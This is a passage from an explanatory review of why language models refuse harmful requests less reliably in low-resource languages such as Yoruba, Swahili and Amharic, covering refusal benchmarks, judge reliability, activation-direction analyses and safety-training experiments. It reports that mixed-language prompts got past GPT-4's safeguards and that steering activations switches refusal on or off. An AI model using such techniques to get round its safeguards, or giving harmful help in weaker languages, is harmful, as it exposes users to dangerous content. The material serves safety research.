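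Many academic tests use small open models, which may make the gap look larger than it is in the most capable models. Tests of knowledge show a clear difference between small and more capable models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares its current models' scores on translated versions of MMLU with their scores in English. The table shows the share of its English score that each model loses. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four models, and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

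| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Bengali | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Swahili | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Yoruba | 1.5% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 13.0% |

The smallest model scores 13 percent lower on exam questions in Yoruba than in English, and the strongest scores 1.5 percent lower. If models gave unsafe answers only because they misunderstood the language, the safety gap should have nearly closed in the strongest models. But the exam scores don't measure refusals, and a model that understands an exam question won't necessarily refuse a harmful request.

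Anthropic's published safety results cover fewer languages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered without helping the user do harm. The requests covered 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Anthropic tested each model both with no added instructions and, where possible, with the safety instructions it uses on its own website.

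| Model | No added instructions | With the website's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

These rates combine all seven languages, but they still limit how large a gap between languages could be. If each language had the same number of requests and every failure was in one language, that language's failure rate would be seven times the combined rate. With the website's instructions, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47 percent of requests, so that language's rate would be about 3.3 percent, and any gap between these languages must be small. Without the instructions, the same calculation gives 37 percent, so the gap could be large.

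An earlier 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly showed minimal differences between the same seven languages. That suggests the gap is now small for well-resourced languages in at least some frontier models. By the thresholds described earlier, Arabic, Hindi and Korean are medium-resource and the other four are high-resource, so none of these results shows whether the gap has narrowed in Yoruba or Swahili. The institutes' joint test did include Swahili and Telugu, but neither of the models it tested was as capable as today's frontier models.

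Developers may also test minor updates in fewer languages. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* describes a shortened evaluation for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, with single-turn safety tests in English only.

### What distorts the measurements

Evaluators often use a language model to judge answers, because people can't read thousands of responses in dozens of languages. Vij and colleagues compared one such judge with human reviewers and found that they disagreed on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. These rates are about as large as the safety gaps the test was meant to measure, so using the judge instead of people could have hidden a gap or produced a false one.

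The judge and the reviewers disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge tended to accept these responses, which makes a model look safer than it is. Some disagreements may not have been the judge's mistake, since most languages had only a few reviewers, who sometimes changed their minds when they reread a response. The disagreement rate was no more than 5 percent in Swahili, so a judge isn't always less reliable in languages with less text.

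Whether evaluators find a safety gap between languages can depend on how they count meaningless or invented responses. In the joint test, these were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. One model answered a Telugu question about a private individual's family with an incoherent story about a film career, then switched to English and described an unrelated actress.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and refuses 90 of them. When it receives the same requests in a low-resource language, it refuses 50, gives harmful help with 10 and produces nonsense for the other 40.

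| Measure | English | Small language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Gave no harmful help | 90% | 90% | None |
| Refused, leaving out nonsense | 90% | 83% | 7 points |

Faruna reports refusals, while Anthropic reports the share of answers that gave no harmful help, so their results could differ even for the same model. A nonsense answer gives no harmful help, so a high score on Anthropic's measure doesn't show that a model recognized a request as harmful. A model that produces nonsense may give usable harmful answers once it learns the language better.

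Translation can also change what a test measures. If a translator makes a harmful request vague or meaningless, a model may answer it harmlessly, and a judge who sees only the English original may call the answer unsafe. For Cantonese, the institutes' machine translations needed heavy editing because the software kept mixing in Mandarin. Shah and colleagues had two volunteers check the translations in each language and report that the volunteers agreed 90 percent of the time, but this doesn't show how many translations they considered accurate.

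A correctly translated prompt may still not test what it was meant to test. One prompt in the joint test concerned the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poetry. The Canadian reviewers were judging answers for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where that copyright has expired, so the request no longer involved a violation. Writing new prompts in each language avoids such problems but makes the results harder to compare with English, as in Faruna's test.

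Many tests also use one language at a time, although people in multilingual communities often mix languages. Lemofouet and colleagues note that mixing is ordinary in many African settings, not a trick to get around safeguards. They cite an earlier study in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards about 40 percent of the time. A model could therefore pass separate tests in English and Hausa and still fail when a user mixes the two.

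Translated tests can also miss dangers specific to one place. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave Hausa speakers answers that described toxic local products as safe for people. An English test is unlikely to include those products, so a Hausa translation of it would miss the problem. Better refusal training might not prevent this mistake either, because a question about such a product looks harmless if the model hasn't learned that the product is toxic. A few local pages about the product could prevent it, if the developer kept them in the training data and the model learned from them.

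## Do models fail to recognize harm in low-resource languages, or fail to act on it?

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases because the model answers in both.

The deletion hypothesis depends on whether models more often fail to recognize harm or recognize it but fail to refuse. A model that doesn't recognize harm in Yoruba may have trained on too little Yoruba text to understand the request, and pages that developers deleted might have helped. If the model recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse, more Yoruba text may not fix the problem. Researchers try to tell the two cases apart by examining the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. They say a model "recognizes" harm if those numbers differ systematically between harmful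 and harmless requests, which requires much less than understanding why a request is dangerous.

### How researchers score a prompt for harmfulness

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and each activation contains 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually examine the activation at the last token of a prompt because it can reflect the whole prompt.

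To find a harmfulness direction, they run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They average the activations in each set and subtract the harmless average, μ_N, from the harmful one, μ_H. Dividing the result by its own length gives a direction *v* of length 1:

*v* = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A new prompt *x* with activation *h*(*x*) then gets the score *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*. The software multiplies each number in *h*(*x*) by the matching number in *v* and adds the products.

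Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (4, 3) and a harmless average of (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 4.8 and the average harmless one scores −0.2. A new prompt with the activation (3, 2) scores 3.4, so it resembles the harmful prompts more.

This difference-of-means method became well known through *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reported that adding one such direction to a chat model's activations made it refuse even harmless instructions. A later paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. Moving activations along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tends to produce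 a refusal without changing how the model represents the instruction's harmfulness. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the same split in GPT-OSS, a newer reasoning model. The harmful and harmless averages were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction, which was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (a cosine similarity of 0.16).

A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it. But the multilingual studies mostly compute a single direction from harmful and harmless prompts at the last token, where the harmfulness and refusal signals may be mixed. Some studies call the result a harmfulness direction and others call it a refusal direction, even when they calculate it in nearly the same way.

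### Is the refusal direction universal?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 languages and found that a refusal direction computed from English was almost perfectly effective at influencing refusal in the others. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and the directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

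The phrase "safety-aligned" limits this claim to languages in which models already refuse harmful requests reliably. Yoruba, the only low-resource language in the study, didn't qualify. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2 percent in English. Adding the English direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

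Wang and colleagues attributed the failures to poor recognition, because harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters outside English. *The Hidden Space of Safety* (Verma and Bharadwaj, 2025) and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* offer similar explanations. The cluster measurements don't fit this explanation well, though. They use a silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when items are close to their own cluster and far from the other. In Llama the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yoruba scored higher than German, yet the model complied with only 3.5 percent of harmful requests in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts were tightly packed, which raised the score even though they were poorly separated from the harmless ones.

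The pattern was clearer in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), which added three languages of the former Soviet Union and tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Harmful requests the model answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
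| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and that directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts don't reliably influence refusal in any language. The published figures don't fully fit the second conclusion, since the Tajik direction had a sizeable effect in Belarusian.

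Ivanova also compared directions across layers. At layer 30, where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. A study of only one layer could therefore miss a signal elsewhere in the model. These results come from one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker.

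### Evidence that models recognize harm but still answer

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, made the strongest case against the explanation that models fail to recognize harm. They extended the prompts of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages, of which ten were high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds Deng and colleagues used. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. In each language, they gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

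| Resource level | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average | Harmless requests refused, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 1.7% |
| Low | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The first four columns of figures show how often the models refused harmful requests. The largest drop is between medium- and low-resource languages, but models differ greatly within a language. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86 percent of harmful requests and Qwen refused 23 percent. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4 percent of harmful requests and 5.4 percent of harmless ones, so its few refusals there did not depend on whether the request was harmful.

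A language model judged which answers were refusals. People agreed with 92.5 percent of the 600 judgments they checked, and most of the errors were answers wrongly counted as refusals. The true refusal rates in low-resource languages may therefore be slightly lower than measured.

Aziz and colleagues then computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They measured how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones using the AUC, the same ranking score that Sabadin and colleagues used for guard models. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 even in the weakest cases. Some models that rarely refused harmful requests in a language still separated them well from harmless ones.

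Harmful and harmless prompts remained separable, but the harmful ones scored lower in low-resource languages. In the earlier two-number example, a cut-off of 2.3 is halfway between the harmful average of 4.8 and the harmless average of −0.2. If every score in a low-resource language is 3 points lower, the averages become 1.8 and −3.2. They are still 5 points apart, but the average harmful prompt is now below the cut-off, so a model that refuses only prompts scoring above such a cut-off would answer it.

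To test this explanation, the researchers added the direction to the models' activations in increasing amounts. Refusals of harmful requests rose in low-resource languages, but peaked at a larger amount than in high-resource languages. This supports the idea that the signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal.

### Recalibration with a few examples

If the scores have shifted, a developer might only need to move the cut-off. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved a classifier based on the high-resource direction. Computing a new direction from so few examples usually worked less well.

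They then built a classifier from ten directions instead of one and set its cut-off for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. They used its labels to adjust the model's activations without changing its weights. When the classifier labeled a prompt harmful, they strengthened the model's harmfulness signal, which made refusal more likely. For prompts labeled harmless, they adjusted the activations so that the model would answer.

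The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the examples, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent on average, and refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Llama needed the examples, but Qwen and Gemma made most of the gain without any text in the target language, which is hard to explain if they had learned nothing about harm in that language.

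Even so, 67.2 percent is well below the 87.9 percent in high-resource languages. In Gemma, 94 percent of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had labeled harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled 68 percent of the remaining failures as harmful, but the model answered anyway. The most extreme case was Amharic, where the classifier caught 84 percent of the harmful requests but Qwen still failed to refuse more than half of the total.

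Some of these failures may come from weak language ability rather than weak safety training. The judge counted garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined, so a model that can't write coherent Amharic would score badly however well it recognized harm. Moving a cut-off would not fix such failures, because it doesn't improve the model's ability to write a refusal.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

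The harmless prompts in this test were ordinary instructions from a different source than the harmful ones, so a model could separate the two groups by style or vocabulary without recognizing harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) showed that token count alone separates such groups with an AUC of 0.69.

They therefore repeated the test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. They took these from XSTest, a set of English prompts designed to catch models that refuse too readily. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, though the paper describes both halves as safe. On this set, counting tokens gave an AUC of only 0.53. The researchers trained a classifier on the English activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B and applied it to machine translations in nine languages.

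| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts (Qwen) | Harmless look-alikes (Qwen) | Harmless look-alikes (Aya) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The classifier distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones almost perfectly in every language tested, much as Aziz and colleagues had found. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, it was still useful in Telugu and Swahili but did little better than guessing in Amharic. The model's numbers may therefore contain only a crude signal, perhaps a reaction to violent or criminal vocabulary, and not the distinction the model needs to refuse one request and answer the other.

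Poor translation could cause the same drop. To check for this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same on this check, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese, so translation quality probably isn't the whole explanation. However, the check can miss the errors that matter here. For example, if a translator uses a word for "kill" that applies only to living things, the check won't catch the mistake because the word still translates back to "kill".

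The drop was also larger in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. After Balani and Panda accounted for both splitting and translation quality, resource level no longer predicted the drop reliably. Nine languages are too few to separate these influences. If splitting is the main cause, keeping more Telugu web pages without changing the tokenizer might bring little improvement.

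### How much of the English signal remains in African languages?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts (the "literal" versions), then rewrote each one in a form more natural to their community (the "localized" versions).

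For each language they took the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe prompts, without scaling it to length 1. They then calculated how much of the English difference, *r*_EN, reappeared in the difference for language *L*, *r*_L:

retained signal = 100 × (*r*_EN · *r*_L) / (*r*_EN · *r*_EN)

A value of 100 percent means the separation along the English direction is as large as in English. A negative value means harmful prompts lie further toward the English "safe" side than safe prompts do. The first number in each cell is for literal prompts and the second is for localized ones.

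| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Every value is below 10 percent except those for Swahili in Llama. In that model, the Swahili difference is about 59 percent as long as the English one and points about 62 degrees away from it. Native speakers who reviewed the models' answers also found that Llama handled Swahili comparatively safely. Swahili gave negative values in Mistral and Qwen, so something about Llama's training must account for the exception, not just the amount of Swahili on the web.

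Localizing the prompts made little difference to these numbers. The literal and localized differences had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, partly because the researchers subtracted the same safe average from both.

Oppong and colleagues interpret the results as showing that models understand harmful requests but fail to connect them to refusal. The answers they collected don't always support this. They asked Mistral in Swahili to help find a buyer for stolen goods, using a literal and a localized version of the request, and it answered the localized version by promising to find one. They cite this reply in the main text as proof that the model understood the request, but the note beside the reply says the model did not understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localized one.

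They also estimated the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1 percent. This measure probably misses many refusals, since a model can decline in other words. Using different prompts, Aziz and colleagues measured Swahili refusal rates of 23 percent for Qwen and 39 percent for Llama.

The study also included AfriqueQwen, a model that other researchers had trained further on African-language text. If missing text were the only problem, this model should do better. Its activations still formed a separate cluster for each language instead of overlapping with the activations for harmful English prompts. Native speakers found that it understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well but Twi and Amharic poorly. It often followed harmful instructions even in English. In Twi it repeated prompts and inserted invented Bible verses, possibly because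 so much of the available text in small languages is religious.

These observations provide little evidence about whether additional text improves safety. AfriqueQwen has had no safety training, so there was no refusal behavior for the African-language text to strengthen. Oppong and colleagues used it only for plots of activations and reviews of answers, and didn't calculate its retained signal. A useful comparison would be to give the same safety training to two versions of one model, only one of which had been trained on the extra text.

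### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Aziz and colleagues asked whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones within a language. Oppong and colleagues asked how much of the English gap between them reappears in other languages. Both answers can be correct, because a much smaller gap can still separate the two groups. Suppose the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are 20 units apart in English, and another language retains 8.6 percent of that gap, as Twi does in Qwen, or about 1.7 units. If scores in that language typically vary by half a unit within each group, a classifier with the right cut-off could separate the groups almost perfectly.

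That can't explain the negative values, which make up half of the table. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower on average than safe ones along the English direction, which should push the AUC below 0.5. Both studies tested Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For literal prompts, Oppong and colleagues found negative values in three of these four language-model pairs, while Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in all four.

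The choice of layer explains little for Qwen, since one study used layer 15 and the other layer 16. It could matter more for Llama, where the studies used layers 10 and 16. Aziz and colleagues used a direction derived from ten languages instead of English alone, but directions from well-resourced languages are roughly parallel. The harmful prompts also differed. Oppong and colleagues included some mild ones, such as a request for an antidepressant prescription.

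The safe prompts are the most likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took them from a safety dataset for English, translated sentences for Twi, and general instructions for the other languages. The difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore also reflects style or subject, in ways that vary by language. For example, suppose activations had two numbers, the first for harm and the second for style. If the English difference were (3, 4) and the Swahili difference were (3, −2), the harm signal would be identical in both languages, but the formula would give a retained signal of only 4 percent.

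Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same prompts in every language, which can cause the opposite error. If the Swahili difference were (0, 4), the model would have no harm signal in Swahili, but the shared difference in style would still give a retained signal of 64 percent, and the prompts could look easy to separate. Their study therefore probably overstates how well models recognize harm, and Oppong and colleagues probably understate how much of the harm signal carries over from English.

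*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) avoided both problems in its analysis of translated prompts. It paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar length and structure, so the two groups differed mainly in the words that made a request harmful. It then translated both groups into 17 languages and trained a separate classifier on each language's activations, so the classifiers didn't have to match the English direction.

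In three small open models, these classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in most languages, including Hindi and Swahili, even where the models often answered harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers. The harmful and harmless prompts contained different words, so the classifiers should have scored higher even if the models were only reacting crudely to vocabulary. Bad translations could be partly responsible, since the prompts came from Google Translate.

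In Swahili, these models seem to have a harm signal that is often too weak to trigger refusal and too crude to reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. In Yoruba and Zulu, the models appear not to recognize the harm. Missing training text remains a possible cause in all three languages, because training on more Swahili might also strengthen the signal.

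## Is the safety gap caused by missing pretraining text or missing safety training?

To show that pruning weakens refusals in Swahili, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in what the developer deleted before pretraining. They would give both models the same safety training, then send them the same harmful requests in Swahili and English. No published study appears to have done this for pruning or deduplication, so the evidence that deleted text causes part of the refusal gap is indirect.

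### What a direct test would measure

Pruning could change refusals in every language, so the quantity to measure is the change in the gap:

effect = (*E*_P − *S*_P) − (*E*_U − *S*_U)

*E* and *S* are the refusal rates in English and Swahili, and the subscripts P and U mark the models trained on pruned and unpruned text. Suppose the unpruned model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests in English and 60 percent in Swahili, while the pruned model refuses 92 and 50 percent. Pruning has widened the gap from 30 percentage points to 42, an effect of 12 points.

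A fuller experiment would also vary the safety training, which requires four models. These Swahili refusal rates are invented:

| Pretraining text | Safety data in English only | Safety data in English and Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 40% | 70% |
| Unpruned | 50% | 90% |

In this example, Swahili safety data adds 30 points if the developer pruned the text and 40 if they kept it. Keeping the text adds 10 points without the safety data and 20 with it. The gap then has no single cause, because each remedy works better with the other.

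Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Penedo and colleagues trained models before and after deduplication in nine languages, but they measured task performance, not refusals. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that models trained on quality-filtered text in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish matched a baseline's task performance with as little as 15 percent of the tokens.

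*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied the repetition of safety text and measured refusals. The study added a safety corpus of 219 million tokens late in pretraining, either once or repeated to fill 500 million tokens. All the models then had the same later training, which ended with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The study measured how much DPO eroded refusals on English tests. A single pass over the corpus produced most of the effect of the repeated version. Repeating safety text may therefore add little to a single pass, at least when the text is concentrated near the end of pretraining, which is not the case for scattered web pages in a small language.

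### Equal safety training, unequal results

The best-known argument for blaming pretraining comes from *The Language Barrier*, in which Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same safety training in several languages. (This is not the group behind DCAD-2000.) They began by translating harmful English requests, sending them to GPT-4, translating the answers back, and having GPT-4 sort the answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. Harmless meant that the model had recognized the intent and refused. They then calculated two rates:

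harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all

In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was at most 2 percent and the following rate at least 98 percent. In nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Maori, the harmful rate was 25 to 38 percent and the following rate 65 to 82 percent.

To look for the cause, the researchers translated an English dataset of safety examples into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 7B that had no safety training on all ten languages together. For another version, they added reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores answers and the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2.

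| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Fine-tuned | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

(The paper prints larger reductions for the high-resource group because it subtracts from the low-resource starting value.)

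The gap was small before safety training and grew during it, even though the safety data was balanced across languages. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help in either high-resource or low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues concluded that the model had probably seen too little text in low-resource languages during pretraining to benefit from safety training. Their reward model was also less accurate in these languages. It picked the better of two answers 49.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 63.3 percent in high-resource languages.

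This argument works by elimination, but it doesn't rule out poor translation as a cause. The researchers used one fairly small translation program for the safety examples, the test requests and the answers. If it garbled Kamba, the model received worse safety training in Kamba, however many examples there were. A reward model trained on garbled pairs would also do no better than guessing.

The measure matters too. The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, which made up most of the fine-tuned model's output. Its following rate was 37.8 percent in high-resource languages and 28.2 percent in low-resource ones. Multiplying the averages gives a rough breakdown of all requests:

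| Fine-tuned Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 22% | 20% |
| Refusals | 16% | 8% |
| Irrelevant answers | 62% | 72% |

Counted this way, the model gave harmful help about equally often in low-resource and high-resource languages, but refused half as often in low-resource ones. Part of the reported gap therefore exists because the model could not follow requests at all. GPT-4's gap remains, since it gave harmful answers to roughly 22 percent of all requests in low-resource languages and under 1 percent of those in high-resource languages.

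In their one direct comparison of pretraining, Shen and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to Llama 2 and to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained further on multilingual text. In low-resource languages, the harmful rate was 70.6 percent for Llama 2 and 68.2 percent for ALMA. In high-resource languages, it was 57.4 percent for Llama 2 and 55.0 percent for ALMA. The extra text may have lowered both rates by 2.4 points, but the gap between the two language groups stayed at 13.2 points. It is unclear how much of that text was in the five low-resource languages, so this is a weak test of what more Hausa or Igbo text would do.

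### Better safety training on the same pretraining

Later work shows that pretraining does not set a firm limit, because safety training can achieve more than a little in small languages without new pretraining text. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained existing chat models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages and also tested them in 16 languages left out of the new training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests that received unsafe help fell from 16.0 to 2.1 percent in those 16 languages, almost the same as in the languages it had trained on.

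Pretraining therefore did not make most of that unsafe help unavoidable. But pretraining may still matter. Llama 3.1 had different pretraining from Llama 2, and Neuwinger and colleagues used a far more capable translator than the 2024 study did. Their success could be due to better pretraining, better safety data or both.

The percentage of harmful requests that still received unsafe help after the new training varied by language and model. The table shows this percentage before and after that training.

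| Language | In the new safety data? | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 20.4 → 2.4 |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 3.6 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 26.9 → 6.4 |

Apertus improved greatly in Yoruba and Amharic but much less in Hausa and Zulu. We would expect this if safety examples in the language itself matter when transfer is weak. Olmo got worse in Amharic despite training on it. Perhaps the original model's Amharic was so poor that its answers were useless, and the extra training made them usable.

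Two other findings suggest that the gap comes from missing safety data. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that training on safety data from high-resource languages alone consistently gave worse results than including data from other languages. Aziz and colleagues found that models often register harm in low-resource languages but answer anyway.

Safety data is scarce because of practical obstacles as well as neglect. Neuwinger and colleagues note that native speakers who can write and check harmful prompts are expensive to recruit, and that a language model may refuse to translate such prompts. They therefore replaced the dangerous phrases with placeholders, translated the now harmless sentences, and then filled in the placeholders in the target language.

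More training examples are not always better. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes an experiment in Hindi in which 40,000 filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that removing poorly translated examples from a moderation model's training data had opposite effects on the two versions tested. Pruning safety data therefore presents the same problem as pruning web text, because a clumsy translation may resemble the text the model will process in use.

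Adding more text in a language can weaken safety if a developer does it after safety training. The same review cites Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can damage its safeguards even when all the new text is harmless. A developer who adds Yoruba text to a finished chatbot to make up for earlier pruning might therefore need to repeat the safety training.

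### Where cultural content drops out

Pretraining may teach a model local knowledge, such as which products sold in Hausa-speaking areas are toxic, but later training may include no examples that use it. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) used a language model to label cultural content in 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The label covered customs, values and stereotypes, as well as simple mentions of food, holidays or local names.

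| Stage of training | Dataset | Share with cultural content | Share among medical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | 30% |
| Learning to follow instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 6% |
| Learning human preferences | UltraFeedback | 18% | 5% |
| Learning to reason | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Part of the drop comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics makes up about 42 percent of the labeled instruction data and 89 percent of the reasoning data, and its problems rarely involve culture. But the share also falls within medicine, so subject matter doesn't explain the whole drop.

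The labeling method exaggerates the drop. Sahu and colleagues labeled entire documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention a festival or a town. They also sampled about 10,000 documents from each language other than English, so 65 percent is not the share in the full corpus. Human reviewers often disagreed about what counted as cultural, and the software's labels agreed only weakly with theirs in English.

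Even so, the largest loss of cultural content in these datasets comes after pretraining, which fits the safety-training explanation better than the pruning one. It doesn't rule out pruning, because CulturaX had already been deduplicated and filtered, and the researchers did not label the removed text. They also did not test refusals. A separate dataset written by volunteers in many languages had cultural content in 68 percent of its items, so later training data can keep such content.

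### Deleting toxic text for safety

Developers also delete web text because it is offensive or dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates to limit memorization and filtering out sexual content and personal data. The released model also had separate safety training. Deleting examples of abuse could make later safety training less effective if a model needs them to recognize abuse.

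In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Olmo-1B, a small English model. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and varied the share of training data that came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25 percent. They trained two models on each mixture, then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 for the models' responses to one set of prompts, ToxiGen.

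| Later treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
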